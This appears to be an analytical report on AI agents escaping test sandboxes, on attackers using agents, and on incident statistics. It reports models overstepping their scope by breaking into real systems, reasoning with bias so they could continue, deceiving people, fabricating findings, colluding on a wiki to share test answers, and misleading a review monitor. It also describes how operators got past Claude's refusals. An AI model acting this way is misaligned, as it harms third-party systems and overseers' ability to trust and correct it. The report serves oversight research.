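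Anthropic took a similar view at first. In July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It listed precautions that could have helped, including checking every path to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

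By September, however, it also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, naming two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when that could hurt someone.

Part of the evidence comes from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while Mythos 5 had clearly judged about 1% that way during the incident. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the instructions. An agent told by its operator that there is no internet has some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence as simulated.

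In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. In one replay it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless". Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

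The case against Opus 4.7 is weaker. Proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but it had assumed this all along. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which it engaged with the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model seems to have misunderstood what it was permitted to do, partly because Anthropic's instructions were vague. Anthropic still faults it for hardly ever checking.

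Techdirt, a technology blog, objects to the word "rogue". If the word implies that the model has its own agenda, the evidence supports the objection. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and AISI describes its agent's deception as a by-product of trying to solve the challenge. But an agent that invents people to get malware approved is behaving badly whatever its goal, so dropping the word doesn't settle whether the models need fixing.

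Pinsent Masons mentions a third suspicion, that the incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful products. That fits poorly with Google keeping quiet about its break-ins for almost two months.

### After the configuration is fixed

Under both explanations, Irregular's exercises should stop producing break-ins of this kind if they are now properly sealed. Irregular told Axios in September that it had fixed all known issues on its side. The two explanations lead to different predictions for tests and jobs in which an agent needs the internet, and for barriers that a capable model can break.

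The AISI study counts against the view that poor security was the whole cause. If it were, careful operators would see almost no further incidents, whichever model they used. Nothing had failed in AISI's sandbox, and AISI had told the agents which networks were in scope. Mythos 5 still went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the five other models never did in their 44 runs. The choice of model seems to matter, although weaker models may have stayed in bounds because they lacked the skill or persistence to leave. Willison takes roughly the view that giving attack agents open internet access without watching them was itself poor security. AISI has since decided to restrict internet access more finely and to monitor evaluations as they run.

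Clearer instructions would help less than one might expect. In July Anthropic thought that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated the scope. But when its researchers later inserted a reminder of the scope into Mythos 5's run, which lasted nearly 1,900 actions, the effect faded quickly. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had come three turns earlier.

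If misaligned behaviour is part of the cause, incidents should continue wherever agents have legitimate access but become rarer as training improves. Anthropic has some evidence for both predictions. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models, and any model that concluded the exercise was simulated was correct.

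Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, but its own tests give some reason for doubt. When it gave models ordinary software tasks that they could not complete inside a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to escape in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Other developers' models also tend to break rules under pressure. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* cites an earlier AISI finding that every frontier model it had tested for cheating had done so.

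The difference between the Claude models may partly reflect a decision that Anthropic now regrets. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on its alignment tests. Anthropic says that leaving out those tasks probably contributed to the released model's unusual misalignment, though it has not found a single root cause. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

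Misaligned behaviour can also weaken the security measures meant to contain it. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real led the monitor to the same conclusion. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour.

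## How attackers use AI agents

Criminals and spies deliberately send AI agents into other people's systems, whereas the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and AISI's agents were side effects of tests. Between mid-2025 and late 2026, criminals and spies handed more and more of the work to their agents.

In June 2025 Anthropic identified an early case, which it called "vibe hacking". The attacker already had access to the networks through compromised remote-access connections and used Claude inside them, with people directing the operations. Three months later the company found a campaign in which people did little more than choose targets and give approvals.

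### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The main account of this campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts and notified victims.

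The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators misled it about the purpose of the work. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection.

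Anthropic's account of each stage shows how the group divided the work. The times come from two examples that it describes in detail.

| Stage | Claude's part | People's part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Named the targets |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Almost none |
| Breaking in | Found a vulnerability and prepared an exploit (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
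| Lateral movement | Collected credentials and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Stealing data | Searched the data and sorted it by value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |
| Record-keeping | Documented the whole operation | None |

In both timed examples, people accounted for at most a seventh of the total time, even when their longest time is paired with Claude's shortest. That fits Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company based the estimate on the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, far too fast for a person giving instructions one by one.

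People still made the important decisions, which Anthropic's researchers put at four to six per hacking attempt, according to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*. Anthropic's own report describes the kinds of decision but gives no total. An operator could have stopped an attempt by withholding approval at any of these points, so the 80 to 90% figure measures Claude's share of the work and is weak evidence of who was in control. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude and would have missed anything the group did by hand or with other tools.

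Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools and wrote little malware of its own. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups could now attempt attacks on this scale. The campaign is only indirect evidence for that, because Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated.

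### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

*Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google had still not widely seen fully agentic attacks on a mass scale. Two weeks later, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, described a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of generative AI, which includes many uses that don't involve agents.

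On 8 September Google described a case from earlier in the year that came much closer. Attackers got into one organisation's cloud infrastructure, then planned, built and ran a campaign to harvest credentials from other organisations. The operation took less than six hours and yielded thousands of credentials. The attackers had prepared instructions for the agents, which then dealt with technical problems without an operator. Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced the operation to someone who was probably after money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

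Press accounts differ on whether the attacker or the AI agents made the initial break-in. SiliconANGLE reports that the attacker broke in first and then set up the agents, while ITPro's *‘We can assume that all threat actors are using AI’* reports that the agents carried out the break-in too.

The six-hour figure also measures speed, and a person could have intervened many times in that period. Google did not present the case as fully autonomous. In the same September report, it said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

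Speed nevertheless worried John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst. He expects criminals to "gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). The 2025 espionage group had to wait for an operator to read Claude's findings and approve the next stage. Each approval took only minutes, but an attacker who skips approvals doesn't need anyone at the keyboard when the findings arrive.

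### The operation Google reported on 16 November 2026

Google's next quarterly report, on 16 November, described a system called exploit_agent that did not seem to need such approvals. The system watched for security patches to popular web applications, worked out which flaw each patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it.

Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a staging server, a machine from which attackers prepare and run their operations. The server's owner had left it exposed to the internet. It also held data stolen from victims and scripts for other parts of an intrusion, including guessing passwords, exploring a victim's internal network and removing rival attackers' back doors. A configuration file contained comments in Russian.

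The comments suggested to the analysts that the attackers spoke Russian, and the victim data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google named neither a group nor a state. The language of a few comments would be weak evidence for naming either, because people in many countries speak Russian and programmers often reuse each other's files.

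Accounts of the operation differ on how much of it was automated. Otto describes an attack with no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion". Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a narrower claim from Google's report, that attackers automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Those steps get an intruder into a network. Moving through it and choosing what to steal come later, and people still gave approvals at those stages in the 2025 campaign.

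The stolen data shows that somebody using the server had robbed real victims, but it doesn't settle the question, because some of it may have come from the password-guessing scripts. One comment in the configuration file called exploit_agent a "pilot", which suggests that the operators were still testing it.

Google's claim of a "first" also applies only to deliberate attacks. In July, OpenAI's agents had already gone from a sandbox to administrator-level control of Hugging Face's machines with nobody directing them. The people behind exploit_agent still decided to attack, but they apparently gave up the decision to launch each exploit, which the 2025 espionage group had kept for itself.

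Most of the other recent cases involved less autonomy. Riley reports that attackers have used open-source agent frameworks to automate separate steps of live intrusions, including one in the US aerospace sector. According to Markovic, the groups trying out such tools include criminals and suspected Chinese spies, and Google found evidence that one China-linked group was building its own attack framework.

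### What agents change for an attacker

Agents make each attack cheaper. Much of the software is free because security professionals wrote it for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attributes the falling costs largely to such software combined with either cheap open-weight models or access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The Hacker News reports that intruders have also stolen credentials for AI services and taken over cloud accounts to run their own AI, leaving the victims to pay for it.

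Some invented figures show why the cost per target matters. Suppose that an attempted break-in takes $1,000 worth of a skilled person's time and succeeds once in 20 tries. Each success costs the attacker $20,000, so only organisations that will yield more than that are worth attacking. If an agent can make the same attempt for $10, the threshold drops to $200, and a dental practice with a few thousand patient records becomes worth attacking. Even an agent that succeeds only once in 200 tries would lower the threshold to $2,000. But the attacker still has to turn the stolen records into money, and that may take as much human effort as before.

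Agents also shorten the time between a patch's publication and the first attacks on people who have not installed it. The patch shows attackers roughly where the flaw was. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days (flaws that already have a published fix) than to hunt for zero-days, because the material to search is limited. But zero-day attacks have also become more common.

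A case from late August 2026 shows how short that time can be. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a print management product, before the flaws became public. Within a day of disclosure, security researchers had used language models to produce their own working exploits. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise was tracking a separate campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one, the intruders gained control of the network's central administrator account within minutes of getting in.

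The PaperCut case is stronger evidence of what language models can do than of how the attackers used them. The researchers are known to have used AI to write an exploit in a day. Investigators only believe that the people behind the larger campaign did so, and Riley doesn't give the basis for that belief. Either way, an organisation that installs patches monthly would have been too late.

An attacker with agents can also work on many more targets at once. In the 2025 campaign, Claude worked on several targets in parallel and kept a separate record of each. Between late August and early October 2026, an attacker with a customised open-source framework scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. An attacker using an agent framework can take on more targets mostly by adding computing power, whereas a human team would need more people.

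Agents are also persistent. According to the NCSC, they search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. They can keep track of their progress over a long campaign, so the espionage group could resume work across sessions lasting several days without anyone having to reconstruct what Claude had already done.

Persistence helps an attacker most when the target has a weakness to find. Real attempts aren't independent, so a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-thousand chance each can't be assumed to give the 63% chance of at least one success that independent attempts would. Against a server with no unpatched flaw and no leaked password, the thousandth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. But if an organisation has left a key exposed and forgotten about it, an agent that looks everywhere is likely to find it. The NCSC says that such a key might once have gone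 unnoticed for years and that attackers can now find it in minutes.

### Where agents still fall short

So far, this speed has made attackers easier to catch. Google says that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code. Trying many ways into a system creates more activity for defenders to notice. Both Google and the NCSC warn that future frameworks may be harder to detect.

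Many AI-written exploits also fail. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two vulnerabilities, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them did not work and that AI had probably written them. He cites the episode to illustrate AI's speed, but exploits that don't work give attackers no advantage.

Non-working exploits create extra work for defenders, who have to find out which of several hundred published exploits are real before deciding how urgently to act. Markovic counts the flood of non-working ones among defenders' problems. These fakes could also lead a security team to dismiss the few exploits that work.

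Anthropic's finding about fabricated results points to the same weakness, but that weakness may be less of an obstacle now than in 2025. An operator who relies on an agent's report has to check that it is accurate, but when a system launches exploits automatically, the result on the target shows whether each one worked. Attackers can tolerate a high failure rate if each attempt uses almost no resources. However, failed attempts make an attack easier to detect, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden still has a reason to check the agent's findings before launching an exploit.

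Attackers who use a commercial model risk being noticed by its provider. Anthropic banned the espionage group's accounts and reconstructed much of what the group had done. Attackers who run an open-weight model themselves avoid this risk. The Hacker News reports that one China-linked group is suspected of breaking into cloud environments to install such a model. The exploit_agent server was connected to both commercial models and locally run ones. As more attackers move to open-weight models, reports as detailed as Anthropic's will probably become harder to produce.

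The known cases may also make attackers look clumsier than they are. Google learned about exploit_agent because its operator left a server exposed. A more careful operator with the same system might not have appeared in Google's report.

### Warnings from the UK and US authorities

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but as of 22 September 2026 nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. He also reports a warning from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. "AI-enabled" could describe an agent that ran an entire intrusion or a person who broke in by hand after a chatbot had helped with the phishing email.

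Two months later the growth had apparently begun. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agent frameworks. Martin's article on the warning gives no figure for the rise. The NCSC's evidence is probably best for frameworks that leave traces investigators can recognise. An attacker who used AI more discreetly could easily pass for an ordinary one, so the rise might be larger than the agency can see. Some of the reported rise might also come from investigators having learned what to look for.

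The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were novel, and that the agents' tools provided no capability that a typical attacker would lack. It nevertheless described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". Even without new techniques, an attacker is more dangerous when agents let them attack a hundred organisations a week instead of one. The agency added that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

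That finding covers what attackers had done by November with publicly available tools. It doesn't show the limit of what AI agents can do, since OpenAI's agents had already found and used zero-days in July.

The framework the NCSC saw most often was ARTEX, which began as a penetration testing tool. The FBI had issued an alert about it on 13 November. According to Markovic, the bureau warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare and energy, among other sectors. Martin reports that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The alert is fairly firm evidence that attackers used AI, because the FBI named a specific tool that runs on AI agents. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because an attacker can let such a tool run alone or direct it closely.

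Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. Martin mentions this only as a report, so it is less certain than the FBI's general finding that attackers use the tool.

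## How many incidents have been recorded

No one has a full count of break-ins by AI agents, and published totals for AI incidents range from 44 to about 18,700. The totals differ partly because "incident" has no agreed definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and adopted a working definition that covers both events that caused harm and near misses that could have.

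### Tallies from news reports and social media

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that identifies AI incidents from the news. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on news, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers its latest additions. The Loss of Control Observatory uses posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from AISI. METR, the evaluator whose staff helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has the shortest list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

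| Tally | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards in the news | Up to autumn 2026 | About 18,700 |
| AI Incident Database | New entries of any kind | May to July 2026 | 148 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Cases on X that show scheming or related behaviour | July 2026 | 306 |
| METR | Agents clearly acting against a user's intention | Up to about June 2026 | 44 |

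The OECD total is so large because it includes every kind of AI harm, as well as hazards, which are events that could lead to harm. One recent entry is about smart glasses that help students cheat in exams. The monitor also groups all coverage of an event into one entry, so *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) counts once, although it covers all of the Observatory's July cases.

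News is a poor source for minor incidents. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news outlets favour stories that are novel, emotive or deadly, and that a case can take months to reach a database. News outlets seldom report a coding agent deleting its user's files. The three researchers designed the Observatory's method to find such cases.

The software searches X for posts that mention AI together with terms linked to scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users do not share. It keeps only posts with a screenshot or a link to the conversation, since these show what the AI did. After a first screening, it scores each case out of nine, and cases that score five or more count as incidents once duplicates are removed. Even an agent that openly ignores an instruction can qualify as "scheming-related". From October 2025 to March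 2026, the method identified 698 incidents in 183,420 transcripts, about one in every 260.

Monthly incidents grew 4.9-fold over those six months, while posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold. Growing interest in scheming therefore doesn't explain the whole increase. But the number of posts is a poor guide to how many agents people were running, and wider use of agents could account for much of the rest of the increase.

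On 29 August, The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported findings that the Observatory had shared with The Guardian, including that incidents nearly doubled from June to July. *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, an online summary, gives 306 incidents for July, a 94% increase, so June must have had 158.

June may have been an unusually quiet month. The same summary gives a running total of 1,664 incidents by August. Subtracting the 698 up to March and the 464 in June and July leaves about 500 for April, May and whatever part of August the total includes. Unless many of those fell in August, April and May were each busier than June, and part of July's jump was a recovery. (The News International gives "more than 1,600" as the figure for 2026 alone, which would leave even more for the spring.)

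Also in July, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This gave users a new reason to examine their own agents and post what they found, and press reports of the July figure don't include how much general discussion grew. However, the Observatory reports that a growing proportion of cases involve more severe deception or misalignment. Publicity alone would more probably have brought in many trivial cases, so this is some evidence that the behaviour itself got worse.

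Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the Observatory considers its figures an underestimate. A case is recorded only if someone notices the behaviour, recognises that it matters and posts about it, and most of the people who posted this year were software developers. A hospital or bank would rarely post a screenshot on X of its agent misbehaving. Most of the recorded cases did no significant harm. In one of these, a gym-goer lost a waitlist place to someone else's AI assistant.

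METR's list of 44 cases is short because METR selected them. Eighteen come from its own tests, in which it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. In 25 of the 44, the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But a list of detected cases can't include an agent that hid its actions well enough to avoid detection, and METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

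### What the companies' own records contain

AI companies have far better records of incidents than anyone can compile by searching X. Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 26 September 2026, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Axios as calling the problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

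Parekh describes the tens of thousands of episodes broadly, as agents getting things done in ways nobody asked for, so the figure is not a count of break-ins. It is probably closer to a count of leads than of confirmed cases. Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts by then, and in a collection that size, a search that flags one transcript in 10,000 produces about 48,000 episodes to look into.

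California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives a much smaller number. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating the company after the Hugging Face attack. He sued on 16 November, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta's press release says "at least 80" instead, as Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, by Bonta's count, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public when he sued. That is at most about a third of them.

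Bonta's complaint presents only one side's case, and no court has ruled on it. The figure of 80 is still stronger evidence than most of his allegations, because he attributes it to OpenAI, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is less clear what the figure measures, because Bonta's account of the admission gives no severity threshold or start date, and "lost control" may be his phrase rather than the company's. The known cases include attacks on public websites and on foreign government databases of health information. But Radar Digital points out that a loss of control need not be a successful attack on another party's system, so some of the 80 cases may have stayed within OpenAI's own network.

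Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail "the full universe of incidents known to the company". His office served a subpoena on 30 September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, even the attorney general cannot check how OpenAI arrived at its figure of 80 or what it left out.

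OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit appeared to single out the company "over a challenge identified by every major AI lab". Radar Digital reports that OpenAI also pointed to stronger safeguards, its published reports and new procedures for spotting agents that go against their instructions. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, also reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer. OpenAI did not dispute the figures of 80 or 27 in any of these replies.

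Pusateri has a point about comparisons, because the suit doesn't show that OpenAI loses control of its agents more often than Anthropic, Google or Meta do. OpenAI's total became public because a state investigated the company. The other three have published accounts of particular incidents, but no regulator has obtained a comparable total from them.

### Attacks by outsiders

Two other series, both about deliberate attacks, have risen steeply. Google's count of zero-days that attackers have exploited averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August.

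Chance alone probably doesn't explain August's high count. If exploited zero-days appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur less than once in 400 months. But they tend to appear in groups, because an intruder may need several for one break-in, so such months are more common than this calculation implies. A single month is also weak evidence of a lasting change.

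Even a lasting change would not show that AI was responsible. A zero-day is counted when someone catches attackers using it, often without learning how the attackers found it. They might have used a language model, bought the flaw from a broker, or found it by hand. Defenders also have AI tools, and may now be catching zero-days they would have missed in 2025. Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and each flaw they investigated was a chance to discover that someone was already exploiting it.

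Google's count also excludes most of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described, because those relied on familiar weaknesses. For example, it would not include an attack in which an agent logs in with a leaked password.

Japan's figures include such cases if personal data was involved. According to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. At that pace, the total for October would have been about 1,600, at least eight times the spring level.

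Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show whether they did. Companies tell the regulator that someone got in, but they may not know whether a person or an AI agent was giving the commands. The number of reports can also exceed the number of attacks. If intruders break into one firm that handles data for 300 others, all 300 may have to file a report. Some of the breaches that companies discovered and reported in October may also have begun earlier.

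To isolate AI's part, investigators would need to examine a sample of breaches from each month and record how many contained traces of an agent framework such as ARTEX. A rising share would be good evidence that AI was contributing more, though it would miss attackers careful enough to leave no traces. The two series don't separate out AI's part, but they come from different organisations, count different things and both rose sharply between the spring and October, so a real increase in attacks is more likely than a quirk in either count. The NCSC's report of a rise since September is consistent with this, and has the advantage of being based on cases in which organisations reported agent frameworks.

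### Why the totals differ by orders of magnitude

Some of the gap comes from counting different units. *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports the individual actions from AISI's July tests, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology treats the episode as one incident. Neither is wrong, but a database that counted actions would record 19 times as many events for these tests as one that counted episodes.

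The severity threshold affects the count even more. The Observatory's cut-off of five points out of nine includes an AI assistant that jumps a queue at the gym, whereas Anthropic's four incidents were all break-ins at real organisations. Language models now do much of this grading, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that they sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their scores in a narrow band. If a large share of cases score near the cut-off, a slightly stricter or more lenient model could change the total substantially.

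Better searching has also added incidents to the record long after they happened. The seven break-ins that Anthropic and Google eventually confirmed had all taken place by late July, one of them in January, but they became public between late July and mid-September. A chart by date of disclosure would therefore show a sudden wave in late summer, although the break-ins were scattered over the first seven months of the year.

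Outsiders also began searching. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A new reporting process tends to raise the number of recorded incidents for a while, even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

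Companies choose what to disclose, so the most open ones can look the worst. Of METR's 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Other developers hardly appear, but this is only weak evidence that their agents behave better, because a company can stay off such a list by publishing nothing.

Some incidents also go unnoticed. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days afterwards, although hundreds of its own agents had taken part. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed their intruder. If the company running the agents can miss a large attack, and victims can miss smaller ones, then every tally probably undercounts incidents that are hard to notice, by an unknown amount.

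Finally, almost none of these totals come with the exposure, which is the number of agent runs in which an incident could have occurred. Without it, we can't calculate the incident rate, the chance of an incident in any one run. A few tests report both incidents and exposure. In AISI's study, 10 of 122 runs went out of bounds, about one in 12. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Much of the difference comes from what each group counted and from AISI deliberately giving its agents internet access, so neither figure can be used as the rate in an ordinary office. No public source gives a usable number of runs for agents at work in companies.

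A rising incident count doesn't show whether agents are becoming safer or more dangerous unless we also know how much they are used. Suppose a company runs agents four times as often in autumn as in spring. Its newer models cause incidents half as often per run, its staff notice a much larger share of them, and it publishes half of what they notice in both seasons. Its published count would more than double, even though each run is less likely to cause an incident.

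| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Incident rate | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Incidents that happen | 200 | 400 |
| Incidents that staff notice | 40 (20%) | 240 (60%) |
| Incidents that the company publishes | 20 | 120 |

The actual number of incidents doubles, which is what matters to the people whose systems the agents enter, but neither the published count nor the rate per run shows this. The published count, in the bottom row, rises sixfold, so a newspaper that had only that figure would report that the company's agents were out of control. The rate per run halves, so the company could truthfully answer that each run had become twice as safe.

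## How many more incidents to expect, and why

The number of incidents to expect is the exposure multiplied by the incident rate. If n is the number of agent runs and p is the chance of an incident in each run:

expected incidents = n × p

An organisation may care more about whether it will have any incident at all. The chance that a single run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs go well is (1 − p)^n, so:

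chance of at least one incident = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula for expected incidents works for any set of runs with an average incident rate of p. The formula for the probability of at least one incident also requires the runs to be independent, and agents' runs often aren't.

### A worked example

In AISI's July tests, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14.4% (the 95% confidence interval). If the true rate is 8.2%, the chance of at least one incident in ten runs is 57%.

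If safeguards cut the rate a hundredfold, to one run in 1,220, anyone who launches 1,000 runs should expect 0.82 incidents and has a 56% chance of at least one. At the two ends of the interval, that chance is 36% and 76%. At 10,000 runs, the expected number is about eight. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack, so an event that happens once in a thousand runs can be routine at a large developer.

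These figures illustrate the method and aren't a prediction. AISI's rate doesn't apply, for example, to a firm whose agents sort invoices. Nine of the ten runs were from Mythos 5, so the 8.2% also depends on which models AISI tested most.

OpenAI measured the rate of misbehaviour in work closer to an ordinary office's by simulating internal tasks for Codex, its coding product. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than GPT-5.6 Sol, received 34 flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600. OpenAI found problems including credential theft and ways around safeguards.

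| Where the rate comes from | Rate | Expected in 1,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's out-of-bounds runs | 1 in 12 | 82 | Almost 100% |
| The same rate, cut a hundredfold | 1 in 1,220 | 0.82 | 56% |
| Serious flags for GPT-6 Astra in simulated coding tasks | 1 in 1,595 | 0.63 | 47% |
| Break-ins in Anthropic's first search of its tests | 1 in 23,500 | 0.04 | 4% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because capturing a flag in a simulation harms nobody, while the six runs Anthropic found all broke into real organisations.

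The last column would change if the runs affected each other. Suppose 1,000 runs still produce 0.82 incidents on average, but the incidents come in groups of 20 because a flaw that one agent finds becomes available to 19 others. The chance of at least one incident then falls from 56% to about 4%, but if any occur, there are at least 20. The package service linked OpenAI's agents in this way in July.

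Agents can also build on each other's work unintentionally, so one break-in can raise the chance of another. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that used the progress a different model had already made against a target, saving time and money. RAND warns that systems with partial patches or unfinished clean-ups may be especially exposed to this.

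A record of no incidents is weaker evidence of a low incident rate when the runs aren't independent. A developer with no incidents in 10,000 runs may have a very low rate, or every run may share a flaw that no agent has found yet. AISI's 8.2% estimate has the same problem because some of its agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. The ten runs therefore weren't independent, and the true uncertainty is wider than the range of 4.5% to 14.4%.

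### What OpenAI's hundredfold reduction covers

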